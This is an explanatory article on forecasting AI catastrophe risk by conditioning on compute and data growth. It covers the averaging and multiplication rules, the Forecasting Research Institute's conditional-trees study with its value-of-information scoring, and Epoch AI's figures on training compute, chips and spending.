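# Forecasting AI risk by conditioning on compute and data trends

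## What it means to condition a risk forecast on compute and data

Some forecasts of harm from artificial intelligence have two parts. The forecaster estimates how likely the harm is under each of several courses that an outside quantity, such as computing power or the supply of training data, might take. She then averages those estimates, weighting each by the probability of its course. The smallest case has two courses. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.6 to fast growth in computing power over the next decade and 0.4 to slow growth. If growth is fast, she puts the chance of some specified catastrophe at 5%; if it is slow, at 1%. Her overall forecast is

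0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.0% + 0.4% = 3.4%.

The numbers are invented. The arithmetic is the same for a forecast with dozens of courses.

A *driver* is a quantity whose possible courses the forecaster conditions on, in this case the growth of computing power. Each of the mutually exclusive courses is a *branch*. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 make up the driver distribution, the 5% and the 1% are conditional risks, and the 3.4% is the recombined forecast. "Risk" here means only the probability of the harm. Lawyers often use the word more broadly. For example, the European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

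The obvious alternative is *direct elicitation*, asking a person for the overall probability of the harm in a single question. Many of the best-known estimates of p(doom), the informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable, are answers of this sort. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) collects some of them, ranging from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. A reader cannot tell from the numbers alone whether these people disagree about how far AI will advance or about how dangerous it will be at that level.

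A person whose probabilities obeyed the rules of probability would arrive at 3.4% by either route. Any advantage of the two-part forecast must therefore come from inconsistencies in real people's answers, or from letting different people supply different parts.

### The averaging rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another occurs. In symbols, for a harm H and a branch B,

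P(H | B) = P(H and B) / P(B).

The probability of H given B is the fraction of branch B's probability in which H also happens. It generally differs from the probability of B given H. In the example, the probability of catastrophe given fast growth is 5%, but the probability of fast growth given catastrophe is 0.030 / 0.034, or about 88%. An expert who confuses the two when answering a survey will be wrong by a factor of nearly eighteen.

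The rule behind the example is the law of total probability. For branches B₁ to Bₙ,

P(H) = P(H | B₁) P(B₁) + P(H | B₂) P(B₂) + … + P(H | Bₙ) P(Bₙ).

Adding up risk across branches works only if the branches are exclusive, so that no two can happen together, and exhaustive, so that one of them must happen. Both conditions are easy to break. "Compute growth slows" and "developers run out of fresh text" could both come true, so a forecaster who lists them as separate branches counts some futures twice. Combining fast or slow compute growth with ample or scarce data instead gives four branches that cannot overlap. If a forecaster leaves out a branch and the probabilities of the rest add up to 0.9, the sum treats the missing tenth as if it carried no risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a version of this warning. It splits the probability of a permanent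 existential outcome into the part that passes through a civilization-scale catastrophe and the part that does not, such as a gradual loss of human influence. Leaving out the second part amounts to assuming that its probability is zero.

A forecast's branches also need precise boundaries, so that everyone can later agree on which branch came about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three plausible courses for AI progress up to 2030: it could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. These are a natural starting set, but a forecaster still has to define them numerically, for instance as growth in compute below threefold a year, from threefold to sevenfold, and above sevenfold.

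Growth rates do not come in two or three sizes, of course, and the rule has a continuous form. If g is the growth rate and f(g) its probability density, then

P(H) = ∫ P(H | g) f(g) dg.

The integral is a weighted average of the risk over every possible growth rate, so a forecaster cannot just use the risk at the most typical rate. Suppose the annual growth factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 6, and the risk is 1% below a factor of 5 and 5% above it. The risk at the average factor, 4, is 1%, but the average risk is 2% because a quarter of the range is above 5. When risk rises steeply at one end of the range, unlikely growth rates can account for much of the average risk.

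### Why compute usually comes first

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one operation on numbers in the format that computers typically use for real numbers. FLOP per second, often abbreviated FLOPS, measures speed rather than the total amount of computation. *Training data* is the material a model learns from, which the AI Act describes as the data used to fit the model's learnable parameters.

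Compute is a useful driver because researchers can measure it, it has grown steadily, and it correlates with AI capabilities.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has compiled training compute for hundreds of models. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The language model GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ in 2020, more than 600,000 times as much. Across the whole collection, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. For the leading language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth at fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Five more years at fourfold growth would multiply training compute by about 1,000, and five years at sixfold growth would multiply it by about 7,800, so even a forecaster who is certain that the trend will continue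 still has to average over a range of compute levels.

Legislators also use training compute. Under the provision in *AI Act Documents*, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", unless shown otherwise, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the link between compute and capability in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In their model, if the growth rate of research and training compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. They checked one part of the model on two families of language models whose members differ in size but share their algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that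 remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. They do not call this decisive, since it rests on two families and the curve flattens somewhat at the top.

One branch of the forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that branch, systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old compute trend continues. The dates extend the 2019–2025 trend, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that later data point to faster progress. The four-year gap between the branches is what matters for conditioning, because there would be little reason to separate the two compute paths if they produced the same date.

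A forecast conditions on data as well as compute because compute does not capture everything. One of the two model families, Llama 3.1, used the same training text for its small, medium and large models, so compute increased while data stayed constant. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for the resulting imbalance between model size and data, their single slope explained more of the variation, about 95%. Sarma and colleagues caution more generally that the same level of input can correspond to different levels of capability, and that the key inputs are often proprietary or hard to verify.

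A good driver should also be *exogenous*, meaning that something outside the model determines it, so capability, harm and people's reactions to harm do not change it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical treatment of compute growth and restraint in AI development, total computing capacity doubles every six months, a rate fixed in advance. The model determines how that capacity is divided among customers, capability research and safety research. More capable systems make research more productive, but they do not make total capacity grow faster.

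The assumption holds only approximately. Profits from capable systems pay for more chips, and a frightening accident could lead governments to restrict them. The three courses in the report by Bengio and colleagues are even less exogenous, because one reason they give for acceleration is that AI systems may begin to speed up AI research. Those courses describe progress itself, so a forecaster who wants an outside driver has to condition on the inputs to progress, which are chips, electricity, money and text.

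### Averaging over branches and multiplying steps

Newcomers often confuse this averaging with a different operation, in which the forecaster breaks a harm into steps that must all happen and multiplies their probabilities. Growiec and Prettner do the latter, and their formula makes the difference easy to see. Let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI, able to do all economically valuable work better than people, arrives within a set period. Let p₂ be the probability that it then takes over the important decisions, p₃ that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing if it does, and p₄ that an initially well-aligned system cannot correct its goals when circumstances change. Then

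p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Each product is the probability of one path through the tree, and the products can be added because the two paths cannot both occur. If every probability in the formula is 0.5, the products are 12.5% and 6.25%, which add up to 18.75%.

Multiplying probabilities along a path requires each factor to be conditional on the steps before it. The steps don't have to be independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out for their two-step version. So p₂ has to be the probability of takeover *given* that transformative AI has arrived, and someone who uses the unconditional probability instead counts the first step twice.

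Averaging and multiplying limit a forecast in different ways, which gives a quick check on someone else's forecast. An average always lies between the lowest and highest conditional risks, so no choice of weights could have put the opening example below 1% or above 5%. A product of step probabilities can never exceed the smallest of them, and it shrinks with every added step that is less than certain. Splitting one step into two should leave the product unchanged, because the new probabilities should be correspondingly higher, but a forecaster who gives every step 0.5 halves her answer each time she thinks of another step.

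Most forecasts of AI risk need both operations. The conditional risks in the opening example might themselves come from a short chain, in which a dangerous capability has to arrive before it can do harm:

| Branch | Weight | Capability arrives | Harm, given capability | Conditional risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 0.6 | 50% | 10% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Slow growth | 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.4% |

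The forecaster multiplies across each row and adds down the last column. Because the harm figure is 10% in both rows, she could instead average the capability column first, which gives 34%, and multiply once by 10%. This shortcut relies on the independence assumption that, once the capability has arrived, harm is equally likely whether growth was fast or slow.

Growiec and Prettner's tree does not include compute, but a forecaster could add it at p₁, the probability that transformative AI arrives in time. She could replace that single guess with an average of estimates for different compute growth scenarios. If fast growth also made misalignment more likely, she would have to run the whole tree separately for each scenario.

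### What people hope to gain

The arithmetic is beyond dispute. The reasons for going to the trouble are claims about people and evidence, and they might be false.

One advantage of splitting a risk forecast into parts is that each part can go to whoever knows most about it. An analyst of chip factories and power grids can forecast compute without holding any view on extinction, while a specialist in biological weapons judges what a given capability would allow. This is plausible for the early parts but less so for the last one, since nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes.

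CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, gives another reason. It recommends forecasting compute growth, algorithmic progress and hardware limits separately and then combining them, so that the result rests more on observable trends than on intuition. In the opening example, though, trends would mainly help estimate the 0.6 and the 0.4, and the 5% and the 1% could still rest on intuition as much as any direct answer would.

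Splitting a forecast into steps is more useful for showing where forecasters disagree. Growiec and Prettner show that very different views can produce nearly the same overall risk. A forecaster who assigns 0.5 to every step gets 19%. Another, who is certain that transformative AI will arrive but puts takeover at 0.3, misalignment at 0.3 and failure to correct at 0.5, gets 20%. Evidence that AI progress is stalling should change the second forecaster's estimate much more, because she had treated arrival as certain. Growiec and Prettner made up these examples and knew of no experts who had estimated the four probabilities. Sarma and colleagues similarly use what they call cruxes, specific questions on which different answers produce different forecasts. They also report that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data, so finding the point of disagreement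 may not resolve it.

The forecast is also easy to revise. If new figures on chip supply cut the probability of fast growth from 0.6 to 0.3, the overall risk falls from 3.4% to 2.2%, and nobody has to re-estimate the conditional risks. Whitfill and colleagues built a web tool that applies this principle to capability, in which a user enters any compute path and gets the matching path for the time horizon. But the same news can change both the probability of fast growth and the conditional risks. A chip shortage caused by a war between great powers might make fast growth less likely and the remaining AI systems more dangerous.

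Sarma and colleagues want conditional forecasts because officials can use them, whereas a government can't tell from a bare 20% whether its choices would change the risk. They are right, but the risk given slow growth may differ from the risk under a policy that slows growth. The 1% in the slow branch is the risk if growth turns out slow for any reason. If a government imposed a cap, developers might move abroad or work harder on algorithms, and 1% could then be the wrong figure.

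The forecaster first defines the harm and chooses the drivers, then forecasts how the drivers will develop. For each branch of that forecast, she estimates what capability would result and how likely the harm is at that capability. She then checks the independence assumptions that let her treat the parts separately, and combines the parts into an overall probability. She can then compare this probability with the estimates people give when asked directly.

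## Defining the harm and choosing what to condition on

"AI catastrophe" is too vague to assign a probability to. One person might take it to mean human extinction, and another a cyberattack that closes a city's hospitals for a week. Their probabilities would differ even if they agreed about what will happen. So the forecaster first has to define the harm precisely enough that a stranger could tell from the news after the deadline whether it had happened.

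### Pinning down the harm

An exact description of the harm needs an event, a threshold, a date and a rule for deciding whether AI was responsible. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked experts about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. Once 2028 is over, epidemiologists can count the deaths from any such epidemic, at least roughly.

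Forecasters have to choose how severe a harm must be to count. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, a risk can count as catastrophic if it involves contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly analysed, set the number of people at 100. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a much higher threshold in *Conditional Trees*, where they asked about human extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000 at any time before 2100. Harms that meet a low threshold may happen often enough for people to check their forecasts against them. A high threshold is closer to what worries people most, but no one could score a forecast of extinction if it happened.

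In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe as human extinction but rejects the definition, partly because humanity is bound to die out eventually. Adding "before 2100" removes that problem. The definition still leaves out a future in which billions of people survive but have lost all control over their affairs. A forecaster worried about that future should write a second question for it, because broadening the first question to include it would make both outcomes harder to settle.

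Attribution is the hardest part of the definition to write. Suppose a chatbot helps an amateur overcome one obstacle in growing a virus, and 200,000 people die. Under SB 53's wording, the AI model counts as a cause if it materially contributed to the deaths. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a narrower test in New York's RAISE bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. McCaslin and colleagues used a "but for" test, which treats AI as the cause if, without its substantial involvement in the preceding year, the event would not have happened or would have been extremely unlikely. To apply that test here, an investigator would have to work out what the amateur could have done with a search engine instead.

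A forecaster can also define the harm without mentioning AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, counting both laboratory accidents and deliberate releases. Such a question can be resolved without tracing AI's part in the outbreak. The forecaster estimates the risk on the condition that AI reaches some capability and again on the condition that it does not, and the difference is a rough measure of AI's contribution. The overall figure, however, includes outbreaks unrelated to AI. The forecaster also has to define "human-caused". The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* requires an engineered biological entity, so the escape of an ordinary virus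 from a laboratory freezer would apparently count under Parry and colleagues' definition but not under RAND's.

### Choosing a driver

Once the forecaster has defined the harm, she needs to choose a driver to condition on. She should be able to measure the driver, so that she can tell later which branch occurred. She should also be able to forecast it better than the harm itself, because otherwise she replaces one uncertain estimate with several. The conditional risk has to differ between branches. If the chance of catastrophe is 3% under both fast and slow growth, splitting the forecast adds work but no information. Finally, the driver should be plausibly exogenous.

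Satisfying all four at once is hard because the best predictors of a harm tend to be closely linked to it, and anything closely linked to a rare harm is usually hard to forecast too.

Compute and data have long records and fairly smooth trends, but of the variables a forecaster might condition on, they are the furthest from the harm itself. She has to infer capability from compute, and then harm from capability, and she can go wrong at either step.

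Conditioning on a measured capability removes the first of those steps. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for example, conditions on AI raising the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helping them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. A biologist can dispute that estimate without knowing anything about chips.

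People forecast AI capabilities badly, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Most of the experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Parry and colleagues found the opposite error in forecasts of a randomised trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, that tested whether mid-2025 language models helped novices with laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with access to the models to complete three core tasks, but 5.2% did.

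A broad scenario of AI progress combines many capabilities in one branch. Ezra Karger and colleagues, for example, have given forecasters slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Respondents can picture a whole world and judge how dangerous it looks, but they have to fill in whatever the scenario leaves out, and different respondents may do so differently. Broad scenarios also do poorly on exogeneity, as does any branch that describes progress itself.

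Compute is therefore a sensible first variable to condition on in a trend-based forecast, with a measured capability as a step between compute and the harm. Compute may still not predict the harm well enough to be worth the effort, and one study provides a way to measure this.

### The conditional trees study

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the questions whose answers would most change people's minds about extinction from AI. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The experts, found through funders and personal networks, were not a representative sample, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 above 10%.

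Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then brainstormed events that might happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee had to consider each event at least 10% likely. The interviewee picked the best one, added detail and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. The interviewer and interviewee then repeated the exercise for later dates, typically 2050 and 2070. The result is a *conditional tree*, a chain of events with a revised probability of the harm at each step. To encourage good suggestions, the researchers offered $1,000 for any that led to one of the most valuable questions.

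Experts tend to talk in generalities, so a separate team turned their suggestions into questions with checkable answers. One interviewee imagined many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" by AI. The final question lists five criteria, any one of which is enough. One is that AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy. Another expert suggestion was that revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, would double every two years. The team required it to double over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030, according to at least one of four named market research firms.

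This produced 75 questions, too many for anyone to consider carefully. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and stand-ins for the experts ranked them separately. A longer survey followed with thirteen questions, including two popular ones from outside the study. The same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, and eleven experts answered random subsets. At the start, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25% and the experts' was 16.8%.

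### Calculating the value of information

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by their *value of information*, the amount by which learning the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty about the harm, on average. A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability x is its entropy,

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

Entropy is 0 when the person is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at x = 0.5. For a harm U and a question C, the value of information is the entropy now minus the expected entropy once the answer is known:

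VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) H(P(U | C)) − P(not C) H(P(U | not C)).

McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two versions have the same expected value.

One superforecaster's answers to the question about people losing control of their lives show how the formula works. The forecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, the event at 0.5%, and extinction given the event at 10%. Under the averaging rule, the event accounts for 0.5% × 10% = 0.05 percentage points of the 0.1% extinction risk. The other 0.05 points come from the 99.5% chance that the event does not happen, so the risk in that case is 0.05% / 99.5%, or about 0.0503%.

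| | Probability | Risk of extinction | Entropy (bits) | Weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 0.1% | 0.01141 | 0.01141 |
| The event happens | 0.5% | 10% | 0.46900 | 0.00234 |
| It does not happen | 99.5% | 0.0503% | 0.00623 | 0.00620 |

The expected entropy afterwards is 0.00234 + 0.00620 = 0.00854 bits, so the value of information is 0.01141 − 0.00854 = 0.00287 bits. This number is small because someone who puts extinction at 0.1% starts with little uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide by the starting entropy, the most that any question could remove. That gives 25%, which is very high by the study's standards, because half of this person's extinction risk comes from cases where a single unlikely event happens.

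For comparison, in the earlier example, learning whether compute growth was fast or slow would remove 4.6% of the uncertainty, even though risk differs fivefold between the two branches.

### Which questions scored highest

The table gives the average share of uncertainty that each group expected the answers to remove.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does little good | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
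| AI cuts many people off from money, votes, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen is feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high and safety indicators are poor | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
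| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned with human intentions | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

These averages are sensitive to individual forecasts. Without the superforecaster in the worked example, the 3.55% average in the second row would be about 0.5%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions within either group.

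They had better evidence that their questions were more informative than existing ones. Superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, such as whether AI would pass a particular version of the Turing test. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.10).

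The comparison somewhat favors the interviews. People on those platforms choose questions that interest them, and hardly any are trying to predict extinction. Most of the interview questions had also passed a first round in which the same superforecasters took part. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues included two randomly chosen questions from the bottom half of that round, and superforecasters gave them 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the popular questions. Much of the gain may therefore come from filtering, which is cheaper than interviewing experts.

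A high score does not make a question a good driver, either. The value of information depends on how much the risk differs between branches and how likely each branch is, not on whether the branches are exogenous or can be forecast. People would worry more about extinction if AI had killed a million people, but those deaths are almost as hard to forecast as extinction. Of the high-scoring questions, deep learning revenue is the most useful for a forecast based on trends, because analysts publish figures for it and it pays for chips. It is only partly exogenous, since better AI systems earn more.

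Only four of the 75 questions were directly about compute, and none of them reached the longer survey. One was whether the time Nvidia's chips take to double in performance would lengthen to five years or more. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that mainly track AI capabilities and investment may be overvaluing those signals, since the experts learned more from questions about alignment and actual harm. This is weak evidence because there were only eleven experts, and it is more relevant to choosing which warning signs to watch than which trends to forecast.

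The score also does not show that an event causes the harm. Someone who reads a conditional risk as the effect of an event can get even the direction of that effect wrong. Will Aldred, commenting on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI cut many people off from ordinary life by 2030 as if it did not. Such an event would suggest that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that a similar group in another project expected larger disasters to lower the risk for the reason Aldred gave.

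### How many branches, and where to cut

Every extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of branches. McCaslin and colleagues combined four high-scoring questions into sixteen branches and asked the superforecasters for the probability of each branch and the risk of extinction within it, 32 numbers per person. Seven people completed the exercise. Their average risk of extinction would be 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened and 0.3 times if none did. By then the average probability of extinction had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, largely because one forecaster had gone from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether recent events or the exercise itself had changed that person's mind.

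For a single driver such as compute growth, two to four branches are usually enough if the cuts fall where the risk changes. In the earlier example, where the annual growth factor ranged from 2 to 6 and the risk jumped at 5, a cut at 5 gives branches with risks of 1% and 5%, and learning which branch occurs removes 6.5% of the uncertainty. A cut in the middle, at 4, gives risks of 1% and 3% and removes only 2.7%. The overall risk is 2% either way, but the cut at 4 hides the jump in risk at 5.

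A threshold that once divided the possible futures fairly evenly can also go out of date, leaving nearly all of them on one side. One of the compute questions required the largest training run to reach 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2030, the median forecast in a well-known model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-3's level in 2020, the largest run would pass that threshold in 2026.

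Vague branches do more damage, because respondents who read them differently are answering different questions. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and had them look for events that would change their minds. One reader of the report could not tell whether a criterion about AI systems copying themselves meant starting up replacements when one copy shuts down or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. The instructions for AI question-writers in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) include a useful safeguard: each subquestion has to make sense to a forecaster who has never seen the main question.

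A precisely worded question can still have an ambiguous answer. The question of whether any AI system would be both capable and aligned by 2070 had detailed criteria, but a "no" could mean that every capable system is misaligned or that no capable system exists. Conditional on a "no", experts on average raised their estimates of extinction risk, while superforecasters lowered theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were mostly picturing a world without capable AI. Splitting the "no" into these two cases would have let both groups give clearer answers.

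### Questions as parameters of a model

In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), Rajashree Agrawal and Molly Hickman, who also worked on the conditional trees study, make a broader case for this kind of question. They observe that experts know more than skilled forecasters but are worse at expressing what they know as probabilities. They argue that conditional questions can draw out the model an expert already has in mind. Each question becomes a parameter of that model, and the expert's answers set its value.

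In one example, an expert first puts the probability of the harm at 10%. She then estimates the probability of a related event, and the probability of the harm with and without that event. Averaging the last two estimates, weighted by the event's probability, gives 13%, and she may decide that this is closer to what she believes. McCaslin and colleagues' main survey could not reveal such a mismatch, because they calculated the risk without the event from the other three answers, which forces the average to match the original figure. Hickman and Agrawal ask for all four numbers and treat a mismatch as a sign that the question made the person think.

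Two people can then compare models. They may disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or how closely it is tied to other events. They may also break the problem into different questions. One might treat a government's handling of two crises as a single question of competence, while the other asks about each crisis separately. Hickman and Agrawal suggest that each person put probabilities on the other's tree, since correcting someone else's model is easier than building one from nothing. They also ban any question whose criteria overlap with the harm's, because a question like "AI causes extinction and the stock market falls" would score well without explaining anything.

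Hickman and Agrawal tried the idea once, at a 2023 forecasting conference where half the participants wrote questions and the other half judged them. The judges found questions written by a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 more informative, on average, than those written by people. Hickman and Agrawal stress that the test was small.

Dai and colleagues have since run a much larger test that scores questions by what people do rather than what they expect to do. They had eight AI models write questions bearing on 293 prediction markets, then measured how far each market's price moved when the answer came in. Questions too vague to settle scored zero. More capable models wrote better questions (r = 0.90), but the best of the eight, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. Those models are no longer the strongest available. The markets also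 covered events that had already resolved, so the test doesn't show how well people's stated updates about extinction predict their real ones. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking that by surveying their forecasters again once the 2030 questions resolve.

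## Forecasting compute and data

A driver distribution for compute is a short list of growth rates with a probability for each. The past trend is the obvious place to start, and Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the forecasting inputs that carry predictive signal. But several factors have pushed training compute up, and a forecaster can't tell from the overall growth rate alone that some of them can't continue for much longer.

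### The parts of compute growth

Suppose a developer has hardware worth K dollars, and each dollar's worth performs p operations per second. The developer gives a share s of the hardware to its largest training run, which lasts d seconds. The training compute of that run is

C = K × p × s × d.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives round figures for the past decade: investment in hardware grew 2.5-fold a year and operations per dollar 1.5-fold. Because compute scales with the product of the two, their combined growth factor is 3.75, which accounts for most of the roughly fourfold annual growth in the largest training runs.

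Spending at the leading developers has grown faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Operations per dollar have improved by 49% a year since 2023, but unevenly. Epoch AI found that they barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Measuring either period alone would give a badly wrong rate.

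Training runs have also become longer, by Epoch AI's estimate about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This source of growth has a limit, because a developer who starts a long run commits to the chips and algorithms of the starting date. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r per year. A run that must finish on a fixed date and starts d years earlier reaches an *effective compute* (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) proportional to

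d × e^(−rd),

which is largest when d = 1/r. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, r = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40, and the best length is about 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029, so they may have reached it already.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training compute in its sample of leading models grew 4.8-fold a year. It estimates that growth would have been 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3) if training runs had stayed the same length. Once runs stop getting longer, developers could make up the difference by paying for more chips.

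The share of compute that goes to the largest run is the least visible term. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The share spent on final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. These are shares of a year's spending, so they combine s and d.

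A developer could therefore keep its training runs growing for a while after growth in its total compute slows, by moving chips from experiments to training. But even if OpenAI had put its entire research budget into final training runs, the roughly tenfold gain would have covered only 17 months of growth at fivefold a year. The share of compute that goes to training could also fall, because customers want the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the supply of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them is growing about tenfold.

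### What the newest measurements show

Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in the training compute of leading language models has become harder to check. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-3 would have reached about 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2026, about twenty times as much. Either growth has slowed, or developers have not disclosed their largest runs. A forecaster therefore has to be uncertain about the current level of compute as well as its future growth.

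Chips and buildings are harder to hide than training runs, and their growth is mostly slower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth of the leading supercomputers to increases in the number of chips and in performance per chip, each about 1.6-fold a year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate of worldwide capacity, based on chip sales and company accounts.

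| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–2025 | about 4× | | Epoch AI |
| World AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3× | 2.7–4.1× | *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* |
| Largest single AI data center, since August 2024 | about 3.3× | | Epoch AI |
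| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | | Epoch AI |

These rates must eventually converge. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute starts at 20% of the world total and grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, their share will reach about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. The total is the sum of past chip sales, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

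Sales growth has changed a lot. The computing power added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations.

### Money, power and memory

Capital is the limit that would affect every developer at once. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), though some of that pays for leases and upkeep. Epoch AI estimates all AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require this total to more than double every year.

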